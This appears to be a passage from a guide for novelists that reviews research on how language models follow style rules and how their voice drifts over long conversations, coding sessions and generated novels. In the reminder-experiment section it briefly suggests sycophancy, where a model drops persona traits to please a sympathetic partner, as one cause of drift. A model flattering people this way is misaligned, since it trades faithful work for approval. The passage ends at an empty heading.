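Software can also stop a model from producing a phrase, regardless of the prompt. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) identified phrases to block by comparing models' stories with human writing. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do, "shimmered" 2,882 times as often, and "heart hammered ribs" (with the small words removed) 1,192 times as often.

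The largest ratios are a little misleading, since hardly any human writes about a character named Elara. The overlap between models is more useful to an author. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of the 67 models compared, so switching models is unlikely to get rid of it.

The simplest way to block a word is to forbid its first token, but this also blocks every other word that begins with that token. If "catatonic" begins with the token "cat", for example, the model can't write "cat" either. The Antislop sampler instead waits until the whole banned phrase has appeared, then goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of its first token and samples again. The new probability is p_old × 10^(−10s), where s sets the strength of the ban.

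At s = 0.2, this divides the probability by 100, but the model can still use a word that the story needs. In one example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry. The probability of "tapestry" falls from 0.99 to 0.0099, but the next most likely word, "mural", has a probability of only 0.0005, so the model still writes "tapestry".

With Gemma 3 12B, the sampler removed every banned pattern from the writing, using lists of up to 8,000 patterns, and the writing scored slightly better than before. Token banning lowered the quality score from about 68 out of 100 to 28 with the longest list. The sampler's main drawback is that it cut generation speed by 69 to 96 percent.

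Paech and colleagues also trained the model to avoid the phrases. At each point where a banned phrase had begun, the training made its first token less likely and several alternatives more likely, while keeping the model's other preferences close to the original. This removed 83 to 92 percent of the banned patterns and left the quality score within about a point of the original. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, removed 80 to 82 percent, and the quality score fell to 55 on the longest list. GPT-5 gave these scores using a rubric that is mostly about errors, coherence and repetition, so they don't show whether readers would find the stories less generic.

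*Antislop* cites earlier work for its claim that telling a model to avoid a list of words has limited effect and can backfire. It did not measure the effect of prompting, so we don't know how many of the 8,000 patterns a prompt would have removed.

A novelist who works in a chat window can't use either method, but she can do something similar by searching each chapter for an overused phrase and asking the model to rewrite each sentence that contains it. New overused phrases can appear once the old ones are gone, so the search is worth repeating now and then with a new list. The Antislop software runs at least two rounds for this reason.

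### Rules that need judgement

Em dashes and banned words are easy to test because a program can find them. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) compared them with less mechanical rules, and found these rates of compliance:

| Instruction | Five open models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid given keywords | 75–91% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Avoid unsupported superlatives | 66–79% | 71% | 75% |
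| Keep a reading-ease score between 70 and 80 | 42–81% | 54% | 60% |

The two commercial models almost never used a forbidden keyword, but they were no better than the open models at avoiding unsupported superlatives. Following that rule requires judging whether the text justifies calling something the best. The reading-ease score depends on the length of words and sentences across the whole text, which is hard to track while writing.

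The instruction "Never explain what he feels" is more like the instructions about superlatives than those about keywords. Both commercial models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, the results suggest that a model that follows an instruction about em dashes may not follow the rest of a style guide.

### Many rules at once

A style guide may contain dozens of rules, and a model that follows each one alone may not follow them all together. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) asked 20 models for a business report containing up to 500 required keywords. When given all 500, the best model included 68 percent of them. Newer models did far better in a 2026 rerun described in Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*.

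In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) used a stricter measure, the share of short essays that broke no rules. Five rules covered features such as length and the number of paragraphs, and the rest required or forbade particular words.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
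| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

The collapse is less severe than it looks, because breaking one rule out of 80 counts as a failure. If breaches were independent, Claude Sonnet 5 would have followed each rule about 99.4 percent of the time with ten rules and 96.5 percent with forty, and a novelist could accept either rate. Still, the decline suggests that each extra rule makes the model slightly less likely to follow the others, especially since the rules Eliav added were the easier kind.

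The format of the rules (list, table or plain prose) made little difference for most models. Putting the rules in the system prompt rather than the user's message helped some models and hurt others.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on harder rules, such as avoiding a letter or making each sentence longer than the last. GPT-5.5 met every rule at least half the time until there were seven rules, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so until there were six. Twelve models fell below half with three rules or fewer. Most style rules are easier than these, so the thresholds don't apply to a style guide.

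The failures were nearly independent, so a model that follows each of ten rules 95 percent of the time will follow all ten only about 60 percent of the time. Each added rule reduced reliability twice as much for rules about structure as for rules about words. Planning before writing didn't help. Letting the model correct its draft, or choosing the best of five drafts, raised the number of rules it could follow by only one or two.

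Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, attribute part of the decline to conflict between instructions. This is compatible with Vasileva's findings, because her software rejected impossible combinations before the test began. Real style guides have no such filter. "Use short declarative sentences" and "vary the rhythm" can both be good advice, but a model may have to break one to follow the other. In Elder and colleagues' tests, a revision step raised compliance by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten. That supports Craft's decision to enforce some rules in revision, although the gains are much smaller than the one he describes.

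His explanation, that prohibitions overload a model while it drafts, has less support. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) reviews an experiment from the same year in which models had to follow rules about form while doing a second task. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, while compliance with rules about the end of the answer fell by up to 50 percent. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90 and 100 percent. But a program checked all the rules in that experiment, and it couldn't have checked for therapy-speak.

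Kutomanov's own test used rules that replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 of these rules with 95 percent accuracy, but only about half as many when the text required as many replacements as possible. Rules that apply in every sentence, as most rules about voice do, may therefore take up more of a model's capacity than rules that apply once a chapter.

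An author also needs a reliable way to check whether a model followed the rules. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave models up to ten instructions at once. Kutomanov reports that with all ten, a program found that 21 percent of answers followed every instruction, while a model acting as judge put the figure at 66 percent. A novelist should use a word search for any rule that one can check.

### What resistance depends on

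Rana's results suggest that a ban fails more often when the habit is strong, but habit alone can't explain the em dash results. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 both used many em dashes by default, but only Claude stopped completely when they were banned. The model and its generation also matter, since GPT-5.4 used far fewer em dashes than GPT-4.1 even without a ban.

Models' other habits probably won't all improve the way their use of em dashes has. Em dashes are easy to count, and users complained about them loudly enough that OpenAI's chief executive announced a fix. Few people have complained about habits such as making a narrator too considerate about a dead brother.

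The effect of wording is less clear. Claude's response to the markdown ban shows that an instruction can remove something it doesn't mention. Rana recommends describing a forbidden word's category instead of naming the word, but hasn't tested whether this works. The instruction "Never name an emotion" already follows that advice, but the model must judge what counts as naming one.

The novelist can test a rule for her own book by having the model write the same few scenes several times without the rule and several times with it, then counting the breaches. If the habit doesn't appear without the rule, she can drop the rule from her style guide. If it appears just as often with the rule, she can try a different wording or plan to fix it in revision. She will need to repeat the test whenever she changes models.

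## Measurements of drift in long conversations

A model that follows a style guide in chapter 1 may have stopped following it by chapter 20. Most tests of single instructions can't detect this because they end after one answer. Researchers measure drift by scoring a model's replies throughout a long conversation. They have done this with dialogues and coding sessions rather than novels, so their results apply only indirectly to novel writing.

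The results help to separate reversion from carry-over, which can change a narrator in different ways. Reversion would make him considerate about his brother, since the model writes that way by default. Chapter 20 would end with the dogs through carry-over, because chapters 17, 18 and 19 did. Restating the voice is the obvious remedy for reversion. Changing what the model reads makes more sense for carry-over, for instance by leaving out the chapters that end with the dogs. But those chapters may also keep the narrator cold, so removing them could cause reversion.

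### A cold persona over 100 turns

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, tested something close to the novelist's problem. They ran DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three versions each: one with no added prompt, one with a system prompt asking for sarcastic, impatient and mildly mocking replies, and one with a prompt asking for replies that were "cold, distant, and emotionless". Both prompts included three example dialogues.

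Each version answered the same 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages, which covered entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. This produced 90,000 replies in total. DeepSeek-V3 scored each reply from 1 to 7 on harm, negative emotion, inappropriateness, empathic language and human-likeness.

Both prompts worked at first. Over the first 33 turns, the cold prompt lowered empathic language by 2.6 to 3.2 points, depending on the model. Empathic language then rose 0.5 to 0.8 points by turn 100.

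A cold persona that gets warmer isn't necessarily returning to the model's default, since its tone could simply be wandering. To check, Reani and colleagues compared each reply with the default version's reply to the same message. The distance between them is D = |persona score − default score|, averaged over the qualities that the persona was meant to change. It shrank for both personas in all three models:

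| Persona | Model | Early distance | Late distance | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 58% |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 61% |
| Sarcastic | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 4% |
| Cold | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 28% |
| Cold | GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 19% |
| Cold | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 15% |

This is good evidence of reversion, but the cold personas kept most of their distance from the default for 100 turns. A narrator who drifted this much would be a little too kind by the end, but he wouldn't have fully reverted to the model's default voice. Gemini's results also show that a model can hold one manner much better than another, so a novelist can't assume that a model that stays sarcastic will also stay cold.

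The cold persona also moved about twice as far toward the default in conversations about mental health as in those about entertainment. Writing a book about a dead brother may cause similar drift, although the model has more reason to be kind when a user describes their own distress than when it writes a fictional funeral.

Carry-over should have worked against the warming, since the context held the model's own cold replies. But it also held the user's messages, and the study used a sliding window, which drops the oldest messages as a conversation grows. The early, coldest replies may therefore have dropped out of the context. If a manuscript fits in the context window, its early passages would stay there.

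The judge's scores correlated closely with human ratings for empathic language (r = 0.97), but less closely for human-likeness (r = 0.54). For each reply, the judge was given three human-rated examples from the same persona and the same part of the conversation, so late examples could have influenced its scores for late replies. All three models are also older than the ones most novelists would use now.

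### Picking up the manner of a coding session

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of drift, found in long sessions where a coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits programs for hours. A model asked for its favourite programming language in a new chat will typically reply that it doesn't have preferences, but after a long coding session it may say it prefers Python because "the feedback loop is instant".

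The researchers measured this without disturbing the session:

1. They copied the context at some point in the session.
2. They asked the copy an unrelated question, such as whether it ever got tired of helping with bugs, and then discarded the copy.
3. They asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner.

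The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. A positive gap can't come from length alone, since the filler was just as long.

This test covered 23 models from 10 organisations and used a single session of 9,643 agent steps (actions such as opening a file). The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the models, and the largest was 1.00. One small model had a gap of −0.15, meaning it became slightly more assistant-like. Neither a model's maker nor whether it reasons before answering predicted the size of its gap.

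The gap also appeared early. These are the results for four Claude models on the same session:

| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.12 |

Across a larger collection of 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first measurement and then narrowed slightly. This kind of drift can therefore appear without building up over hundreds of pages, so it makes sense for a novelist to look for it in the first few scenes.

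The most likely explanation is carry-over. Most of the 23 models were given a transcript that Claude had written, and they seem to have picked up its style. Shuffled sessions and unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real one, so the models were responding to the kind of text rather than to its particular history. This suggests that the general style of the pages in a novelist's context window affects the model's voice, whether or not those pages concern the scene she is writing.

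Drift was greatest for instructions that left room for interpretation. When asked for a single command with no introduction, one Claude model wrote a reply nearly 14 times as long after the real session as after filler. Requests for exactly one word or one exact line of code still worked perfectly. Most instructions about voice also leave room for interpretation, because many different sentences could satisfy them.

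### Summaries and reminders

Like the Claude app, coding tools summarise the older messages in a long session, a step called compaction. Ding and colleagues compared the gap before and after 169 compactions and found an average change of −0.03, which is practically zero.

They didn't establish why, but their other results suggest a reason. If drift can begin within 25 steps, and almost any real session text can cause it, the text that remains after a compaction may be enough to sustain it. A summary may therefore not give the novelist a fresh start. It might still help against a verbal tic, since it removes the sentences that contain the tic along with the good ones.

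Restating the instruction worked much better. The researchers inserted a reminder, about 78 tokens long, that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, followed by an example of a short answer to a coding request. In ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, this raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91, and the effect lasted for about 100 more messages. Stating the same instructions twice without the example worked equally well, with a score of 2.99. Restating the session's original goal helped at first, but the benefit faded.

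Some of the improvement came from the interruption itself. An unrelated exchange in the same format, about subjects such as converting kilometres to metres, raised the score to about 2. The rest came from the reminder's content, which nearly dictated the answers by stating that the model had no preferences just before a question about them. A prose voice is harder to restore because a single sentence can't specify how to write the thousands of sentences that follow.

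When Ding and colleagues tested the two halves of the reminder separately, each fixed only the problem it addressed. The statement about being an assistant restored the cautious answers, but most replies still broke the format. The demonstration restored the format but not the cautious answers. By the same logic, reminding the model to use short sentences probably won't stop the narrator from explaining his feelings.

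The measured size of the drift depends a lot on which model judges it. Across the 57 sessions, five judge models gave Claude Sonnet 5 average gaps from −0.12 to 0.17, so even the direction of the drift varied by judge. The judges' rankings of which models drifted most were more consistent. Newer models still vary widely. In tests from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

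### What the Assistant Axis can tell an author

Drift is also visible inside a model. Lu and colleagues tracked it in their three models along what they call the Assistant Axis, the dimension that separates the default assistant from roles such as ghost and bard. They simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects.

The models stayed in the assistant's usual range when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them on philosophical questions about AI.

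Writing is one of the subjects that kept the models close to the assistant, but this doesn't necessarily mean that an author will struggle to move a model out of its default voice. The axis measures which persona a model is acting as, and we can learn little from it about the prose that the persona produces. All the persona dimensions together accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in the models' activity during ordinary replies. Lu and colleagues think much of the rest reflects the content and syntax of the reply, which is where most of a narrator's voice would be.

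Ding and colleagues found more direct evidence that a model's voice doesn't always change with its position on the axis. They pushed the internal activity of a drifted Qwen 3 32B model back toward the assistant end. The activity moved as intended, but the answers didn't regain the assistant's manner. So a model can probably also write in an unusual voice without moving far along the axis.

The average for writing conversations also combines requests that had different effects. Requests for a particular authorial voice, such as a request to make a text "feel rougher, more ironic", were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant persona, while requests to edit or refine a text kept them near it. If this affects the prose at all, a long series of small corrections could bring the assistant's manner back into a chapter that began well, though nobody has tested this.

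The user's latest message predicted where the model's next reply would fall on the axis, explaining 53 to 77 percent of the variation. It explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. These are correlations, and each message depends on the conversation before it, but they give the novelist a reason to describe the voice in each chapter request instead of relying on what she wrote at the start.

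### Does the manuscript drown out the style guide?

A popular explanation for drift is attention decay. When a model computes the next token, each of its attention components assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and those weights add up to 1. As the conversation grows, the same total is divided among more tokens, so the original instructions may receive less of it.

The idea goes back to Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave chatbots instructions, had them talk to each other, and found significant drift within eight rounds in models such as Llama 2 Chat 70B and GPT-3.5.

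They also proposed a remedy called split-softmax, which increases the model's attention to the system prompt. If the prompt has a share π of the attention, the method raises it to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights to keep the total at 1. With π = 0.01 and k = 0.5, the prompt's share rises from 1 percent to 10 percent. An author working in a chat window can't use this method.

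If the novelist's style guide is 1,500 tokens long, it makes up 7.7 percent of the context when she has written 10,000 words (about 18,000 tokens), and 0.8 percent at 100,000 words (about 180,000 tokens). The guide could plausibly lose influence as the manuscript grows.

But the guide's share of the tokens does not measure its influence. It would receive 0.8 percent of the attention only if the model weighted every token equally, and models learn to weight tokens by their content. The instruction "write in French" takes up a few tokens and sets the language of the whole reply. A token's influence can also differ from the attention it receives. In Rana's experiment on forbidden words, how much attention the model gave the word did not affect whether the model avoided it.

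Reani and colleagues gave three models the same persona prompts and user messages. GPT-4o-mini lost 61 percent of its sarcastic distance, while Gemini lost 4 percent. Differences in reply length are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Attention decay may contribute to drift, but the prompt's share of the tokens can't predict how much a model will drift.

Drift also depends on the kind of rule. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* describes 4,416 trials with 12 models. Compliance with prohibitions fell from 73 percent at turn 5 to 33 percent at turn 16, while compliance with rules that required something stayed at 100 percent. The paper attributes the difference to a combination of attention decay and carry-over. When a model follows a positive rule, it leaves an example in the conversation that encourages it to follow the rule again,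 but obeying a prohibition leaves no such example.

This justifies Craft's preference for positive rules better than his theory that prohibitions overload a model as it drafts. The experiment that Kutomanov reviews, in which prohibitions held up well during a second task, didn't involve a growing conversation. Over many chapters, "end the scene on something he does" may last longer than "never explain what he feels", because each chapter written that way gives the model another example. The trials tested agents' behaviour rather than prose, so they are a reason to try the positive wording but don't prove that it works better.

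### When to remind the model, and what to write

Reminders are one of the few remedies that any author can use. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues compared several kinds in a September 2026 experiment. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with high or moderate ADHD symptoms telling a friend, played by DeepSeek, about a day at school. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them the student's.

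Every four turns, all four models rated the latest exchange on an 18-item questionnaire about ADHD symptoms, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The total could range from 0 to 54. A falling score meant the student was showing fewer of the symptoms in the persona description.

The reminders differed in content:

- One kind repeated the whole persona description.
- Another told the model in two sentences to remember its persona and continue in a way that reflected it.
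- The most specific kind was a new note of two to four sentences. A separate monitor model compared the latest ratings with the first ones, identified which behaviours had faded or become too strong, and wrote an instruction to suit the current conversation.

The timing of the reminders also differed. Some conversations had them after turns 8, 16 and 24, while others had one whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting level. The specific notes were always timed by the score. Each reminder was visible for one reply, and then the software removed it.

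| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Whole description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Whole description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific note | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column compares the rate of decline after turn 8 with the rate in conversations that had no reminders, so the 87 percent for specific notes describes the change in that rate, not how much of the persona they preserved. Conversations with these notes still lost more than a quarter of their starting score, much of it before the first reminder could take effect.

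Waiting for drift before sending a reminder gave no clear advantage over a fixed schedule. Leins and colleagues point out that this method can respond only after the persona has drifted. With fixed wording, it typically took four or five reminders per conversation, compared with three on the schedule. A novelist who wants a simple routine can therefore put a reminder in every chapter request without first checking for drift.

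The effect of reminders given on a fixed schedule wore off quickly. The average score barely changed over four-turn stretches with a reminder, but fell by about five points over stretches without one. The five-point figure includes the steep decline at the start, so it exaggerates the contrast. In separate runs, five reminders worked slightly better than three.

Repeating the whole description worked a little better than the two-sentence reminder, which produced no statistically clear improvement when symptoms were moderate. Leins and colleagues suggest that a vague reminder may be enough to restore an obvious persona but not a subtle one, though they didn't test this directly. A reticent narrator is fairly subtle, so pasting in the relevant part of the style guide may help him more than writing "remember the style guide".

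The specific notes did best by far, but the experiment doesn't show why. The monitor that wrote them used recent conversation, detailed ratings and the persona description, and no condition tested these separately. The monitor also used the questionnaire that measured success, so its notes may have raised the model's scores without making it a more convincing student. The target was the model's own behaviour in the first four turns, which could have been a poor version of the persona. No people rated the conversations.

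Some of the decline may also have causes other than forgetting. A student who has already described losing the homework has less reason to mention it again, and this would register as a fading symptom on the questionnaire. Sycophancy is another possible cause, since a model may drop its more awkward traits to please a sympathetic friend.

For the novelist, a specific note might be: "In the last chapter he told his sister twice that he felt guilty. In this one, when she mentions the funeral, he talks about the car." She could write it herself or get it from a second conversation that compares the latest chapter with an early one. If her software allows it, she could delete the note afterwards, as in the experiment. This would keep the mention of guilt from staying in the context window, where it could end up in the prose as Craft's planning notes did.

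### When models write to each other

Some writers let models exchange drafts and comments with little human involvement. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied 20-turn debates on a controversial topic, either between two copies of one model or between two different models.

The copies began in similar ways, then moved toward endings characteristic of the model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these endings attractors. When they mapped the replies by similarity, different models' debates ended in different regions, and repeated runs ended in comparable places. The pattern held when they removed the instructions to take opposing sides.

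Ko and Geiping's main separation score is weaker evidence than it appears. They treat any value above 1 as a sign that two models' regions are separate, but the score can't fall below 1 even if the regions overlap completely. It divides the average squared distance between the two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and that average always includes the spread.

The differences in manner are easier to interpret. A judge model scored how often each debater commented on the conversation itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.331 and the next-highest model scored 0.116. By the end, one of Claude's debates included the line "The conversation was real and constrained." A narrator who began to talk like that would have drifted far from the events of the story.

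When two different models debated, each usually moved toward the other's typical ending. On a scale where 0 means a model ended where it would have alone and 1 means it ended where its partner would have, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. Claude's partners also began to comment more on the conversation. A model can therefore drift toward its own habits and its partner's at the same time, and some models are much easier to influence than others.

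When a novelist uses one model to draft and another to criticise, the drafting model may adopt some of the critic's style if it reads pages of the critic's comments. To reduce this risk, she could pass on only a short list of faults, or paste the revised chapter into a new conversation.

Clear labels may also reduce drift. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) studied echoing, in which one model in a conversation gradually starts to mirror the other. They stored the conversation with neutral speaker names, then showed each model a version that marked every message as its own or its partner's. With the wording otherwise unchanged, personas drifted less in all three models they tested, and human checkers found no remaining echoing. The conversations had at most 20 messages. An author could similarly label one passage as the narrator's voice and another as criticism that the model should not imitate,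 though Luo and Laban didn't test such labels.

### From conversations to a manuscript

These studies scored warmth, symptoms, opinions and similarity of content. None measured whether a narrator keeps the same voice through a novel, for example by comparing sentence rhythm or narrative distance in early and late chapters. The conversations were also short compared with a novel. The longest persona test had 100 replies per conversation, and the reminder experiment had only 14 replies by the student.

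A model might hold a voice better in a manuscript than in a conversation. In most of these dialogues, half the messages came from somebody else, often a person who wanted help or a friendly listener. In a novel, most of the context could be the narrator's own prose, so carry-over would more often help preserve the voice. But each chapter gives the model thousands of words in which to slip, and a slip that the novelist doesn't correct becomes part of what the model imitates, so errors can build up in long stories.

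A writer can find out which kind of drift she has by generating the same scene from chapter 20 several times under each of three conditions. The model reads the style guide and the whole manuscript in the first, the guide and only the first few chapters in the second, and the guide alone in the third. She should give it the same brief plot summary each time, so that missing facts don't affect the scene.

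If the narrator explains his feelings even when the model has read only the guide, the problem is resistance to the instruction, and the writer needs a better guide or a revision step. If he is reserved when the model has read the early chapters but not when it has read the whole manuscript, the later chapters are probably the cause, and she can search them for explanations the model may have copied. If she finds none, reversion is more likely, and a specific reminder in each chapter request is the better remedy.

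## What changes over the length of a generated story or novel

Studies of long generated fiction are closer to a novelist's situation than studies of dialogue, but most of them test for contradictions in the story. A method that prevents contradictions may not stop a narrator from turning sentimental halfway through.

### Contradictions in stories of up to 10,000 words

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, gave 21 models and writing systems 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts supplied only a premise. Others supplied an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to join up. OpenAI's o4-mini then searched each story for passages that conflicted, and quoted both passages for every contradiction it reported. It looked for 19 kinds of error in five categories:

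- Timeline and plot: a journey takes two different lengths of time, or the story drops a mystery.
- Characterisation: someone forgets a person she has met, or loses a skill.
- World-building: a city moves, or magic stops obeying its own rules.
- Factual detail: names, ages or eye colours change.
- Narrative and style: the point of view, tone or prose style changes for no reason.

Only the last category concerns voice. Most of the errors that o4-mini found were about facts and timelines.

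Errors increased roughly in line with length, with a correlation of 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. DeepSeek's higher correlation means that its errors followed length more closely, not that they increased faster. The two models made almost the same number of errors per 10,000 words, 0.520 for Claude and 0.541 for DeepSeek.

An error count that grows in proportion to length implies a steady error rate, so page 30 of a story needn't have more mistakes than page 3. Contradictions tended to appear around the middle of the stories rather than at the end. These results therefore don't show that models get worse as they write, even at keeping facts straight.

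### Why style errors looked so rare

Narrative and style errors had almost no correlation with errors in the other categories. They also seemed more local. When the point of view slipped, the conflicting passages were on average 4.7 percent of the story's length apart, or about 420 words in a 9,000-word story. For contradictions about geography, the average gap was 31 percent, or about 2,800 words. Li and colleagues conclude that stylistic and factual errors have different causes, and that checking short stretches of text may be enough to catch the stylistic ones.

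I doubt this applies to voice. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's stories, o4-mini found 0.004 narrative and style errors per 10,000 words, or one in every 25 novels of 100,000 words. That seems implausibly low, probably because o4-mini was looking for pairs of passages that clash. A narrator who becomes slightly warmer in every chapter may never produce such a pair.

The researchers' validation test gives another reason for doubt. They had a model plant 1,000 errors in 200 stories, with 200 errors from each of five categories. The checker found 35 percent of the narrative errors and 57 to 63 percent of the errors in each of the other categories. If it misses most style errors, their low correlation with other errors is weak evidence.

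Two professional web novelists read the same stories and found, on average, only 9 percent of the narrative errors. They earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, so they were probably reading fast. Still, one quick read of a manuscript may not show a novelist where the voice has slipped.

Entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, may be an even less useful warning sign for voice. In two Qwen models, passages with errors had 12 and 19 percent higher entropy than the stories as a whole, and Li and colleagues suggest checking the text whenever entropy rises. But a narrator who reverts to the default voice is probably using the words the model is most likely to generate, so entropy might fall when he starts explaining himself.

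### From 10,000 words to 100,000

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, tested stories as long as a novel. Their system, NSTAgent, works in chapters:

1. A planner writes a premise and a chapter outline, which then stays fixed.
2. For each chapter, the model receives the original request, the outline and a set of notes on the story so far.
3. It can search the earlier chapters or read one in full.
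4. It writes the chapter, which a program rejects if the length is more than 20 percent off target.
5. It updates the notes.

The notes, which Wan and Chen call the narrative state, have three parts. One describes each character's current location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. Another records past events, and the third lists unresolved setups, such as a planted clue. The rival method, RollSum, rewrites a plain summary after every chapter, and the model gets only that summary and the outline when it writes the next chapter.

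Counting errors in a whole novel was unreliable. With an earlier version of the system, the judge model reported 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words but only 9.3 in stories five times as long, probably because it couldn't list them all. Wan and Chen therefore told the judge to read the whole story but report only errors that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words, except for abandoned plot threads, which it looked for throughout.

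At 100,000 words, the notes clearly helped. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 7.24 errors per 10,000 words with them and 11.82 with the summary. GPT-5.6 Luna made 7.22 and 9.37. These figures include all five categories. Here are the narrative and style errors alone, per 10,000 words:

| Model and method | 10,000-word stories | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, notes | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
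| DeepSeek, summary | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, notes | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Neither method shows a steady increase between 20,000 and 100,000 words. But a consistent voice isn't necessarily the one the author wanted. The chapter prompts contained no style guide or sample passages. A model could get a perfect score for stylistic consistency by writing all forty chapters in its default voice.

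The default voice may well explain the result, because the models were given little earlier prose to imitate. RollSum provided none, and NSTAgent provided it only on request. GPT-5.6 Luna opened an earlier chapter about 28 times over a forty-chapter novel. A reticent narrator would be harder to keep consistent under these conditions, since the model wouldn't write that way by default.

It is also unclear how well the judge detects changes of style. To check for false alarms, Wan and Chen inserted pairs of statements that didn't contradict each other into finished stories. The judge reported an error for 79 percent of these pairs, usually a style shift caused by the inserted text. Some of these reports may be correct, since an inserted sentence can easily clash with the prose around it. The judge therefore seems to notice sudden intrusions, but this test doesn't show whether it would notice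 a voice that changes a little in each chapter.

### Do these systems preserve voice or only facts?

The notes in NSTAgent have no field for style. The model can use a correction tool to fix factual mistakes in earlier chapters, but its instructions forbid stylistic polishing. If the narrator tells his sister in chapter 12 how guilty he feels, the system records that she now knows but has no step for checking whether he should have said it.

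The notes could even make this narrator worse. They include each character's emotional state, so by chapter 13 the model may be reading that the narrator is devastated and hiding it. Craft found that this kind of planning material leaked into his prose.

Weak evidence suggests that seeing earlier prose helps. In a test on 20,000-word stories, DeepSeek made 0.31 narrative and style errors per 10,000 words with the full system, 0.43 without the notes, and 0.50 without the tools for reading and correcting earlier chapters. These differences come from few errors, and the judge has the limitations described above.

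Long-fiction systems differ a lot in what they carry from one chapter to the next. Pageshift Entertainment has built one that carries information about style. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter base model on about 6,000 public-domain books. They used other models to work out a plan for each book, then trained theirs to write the plan before the book. The plan includes a style profile of about 35 points on matters such as diction, sentence structure, punctuation and narrative voice.

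This goes beyond prompting alone, but while the model writes, the plan sits in its context window much as an author's style guide would, so we can ask whether its influence lasts. Zierstek and colleagues scored how closely each chapter followed its own chapter plan, using 360 requests for books:

| Chapter | Plan-following score |
|---|---|
| First | 73.1% |
| Second | 65.4% |
| Last one evaluated | 50.8% |

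The drop after the first chapter is partly due to the design, because the model plans that chapter separately and directly from the plan for the whole book. The later decline was uneven, with some chapters scoring as low as 37.2 percent. The scores measure whether planned content appears in the chapter, so they don't show whether the model followed the style profile any better.

In typical generations, about half of the model's attention went to material before the current chapter, and when the researchers examined a later chapter, the model was still attending strongly to the plan. This fits poorly with the theory that a style guide loses its effect because a growing manuscript takes attention away from it. Here, the model seems to have followed its instructions less while still attending to them.

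### When a book starts to repeat itself

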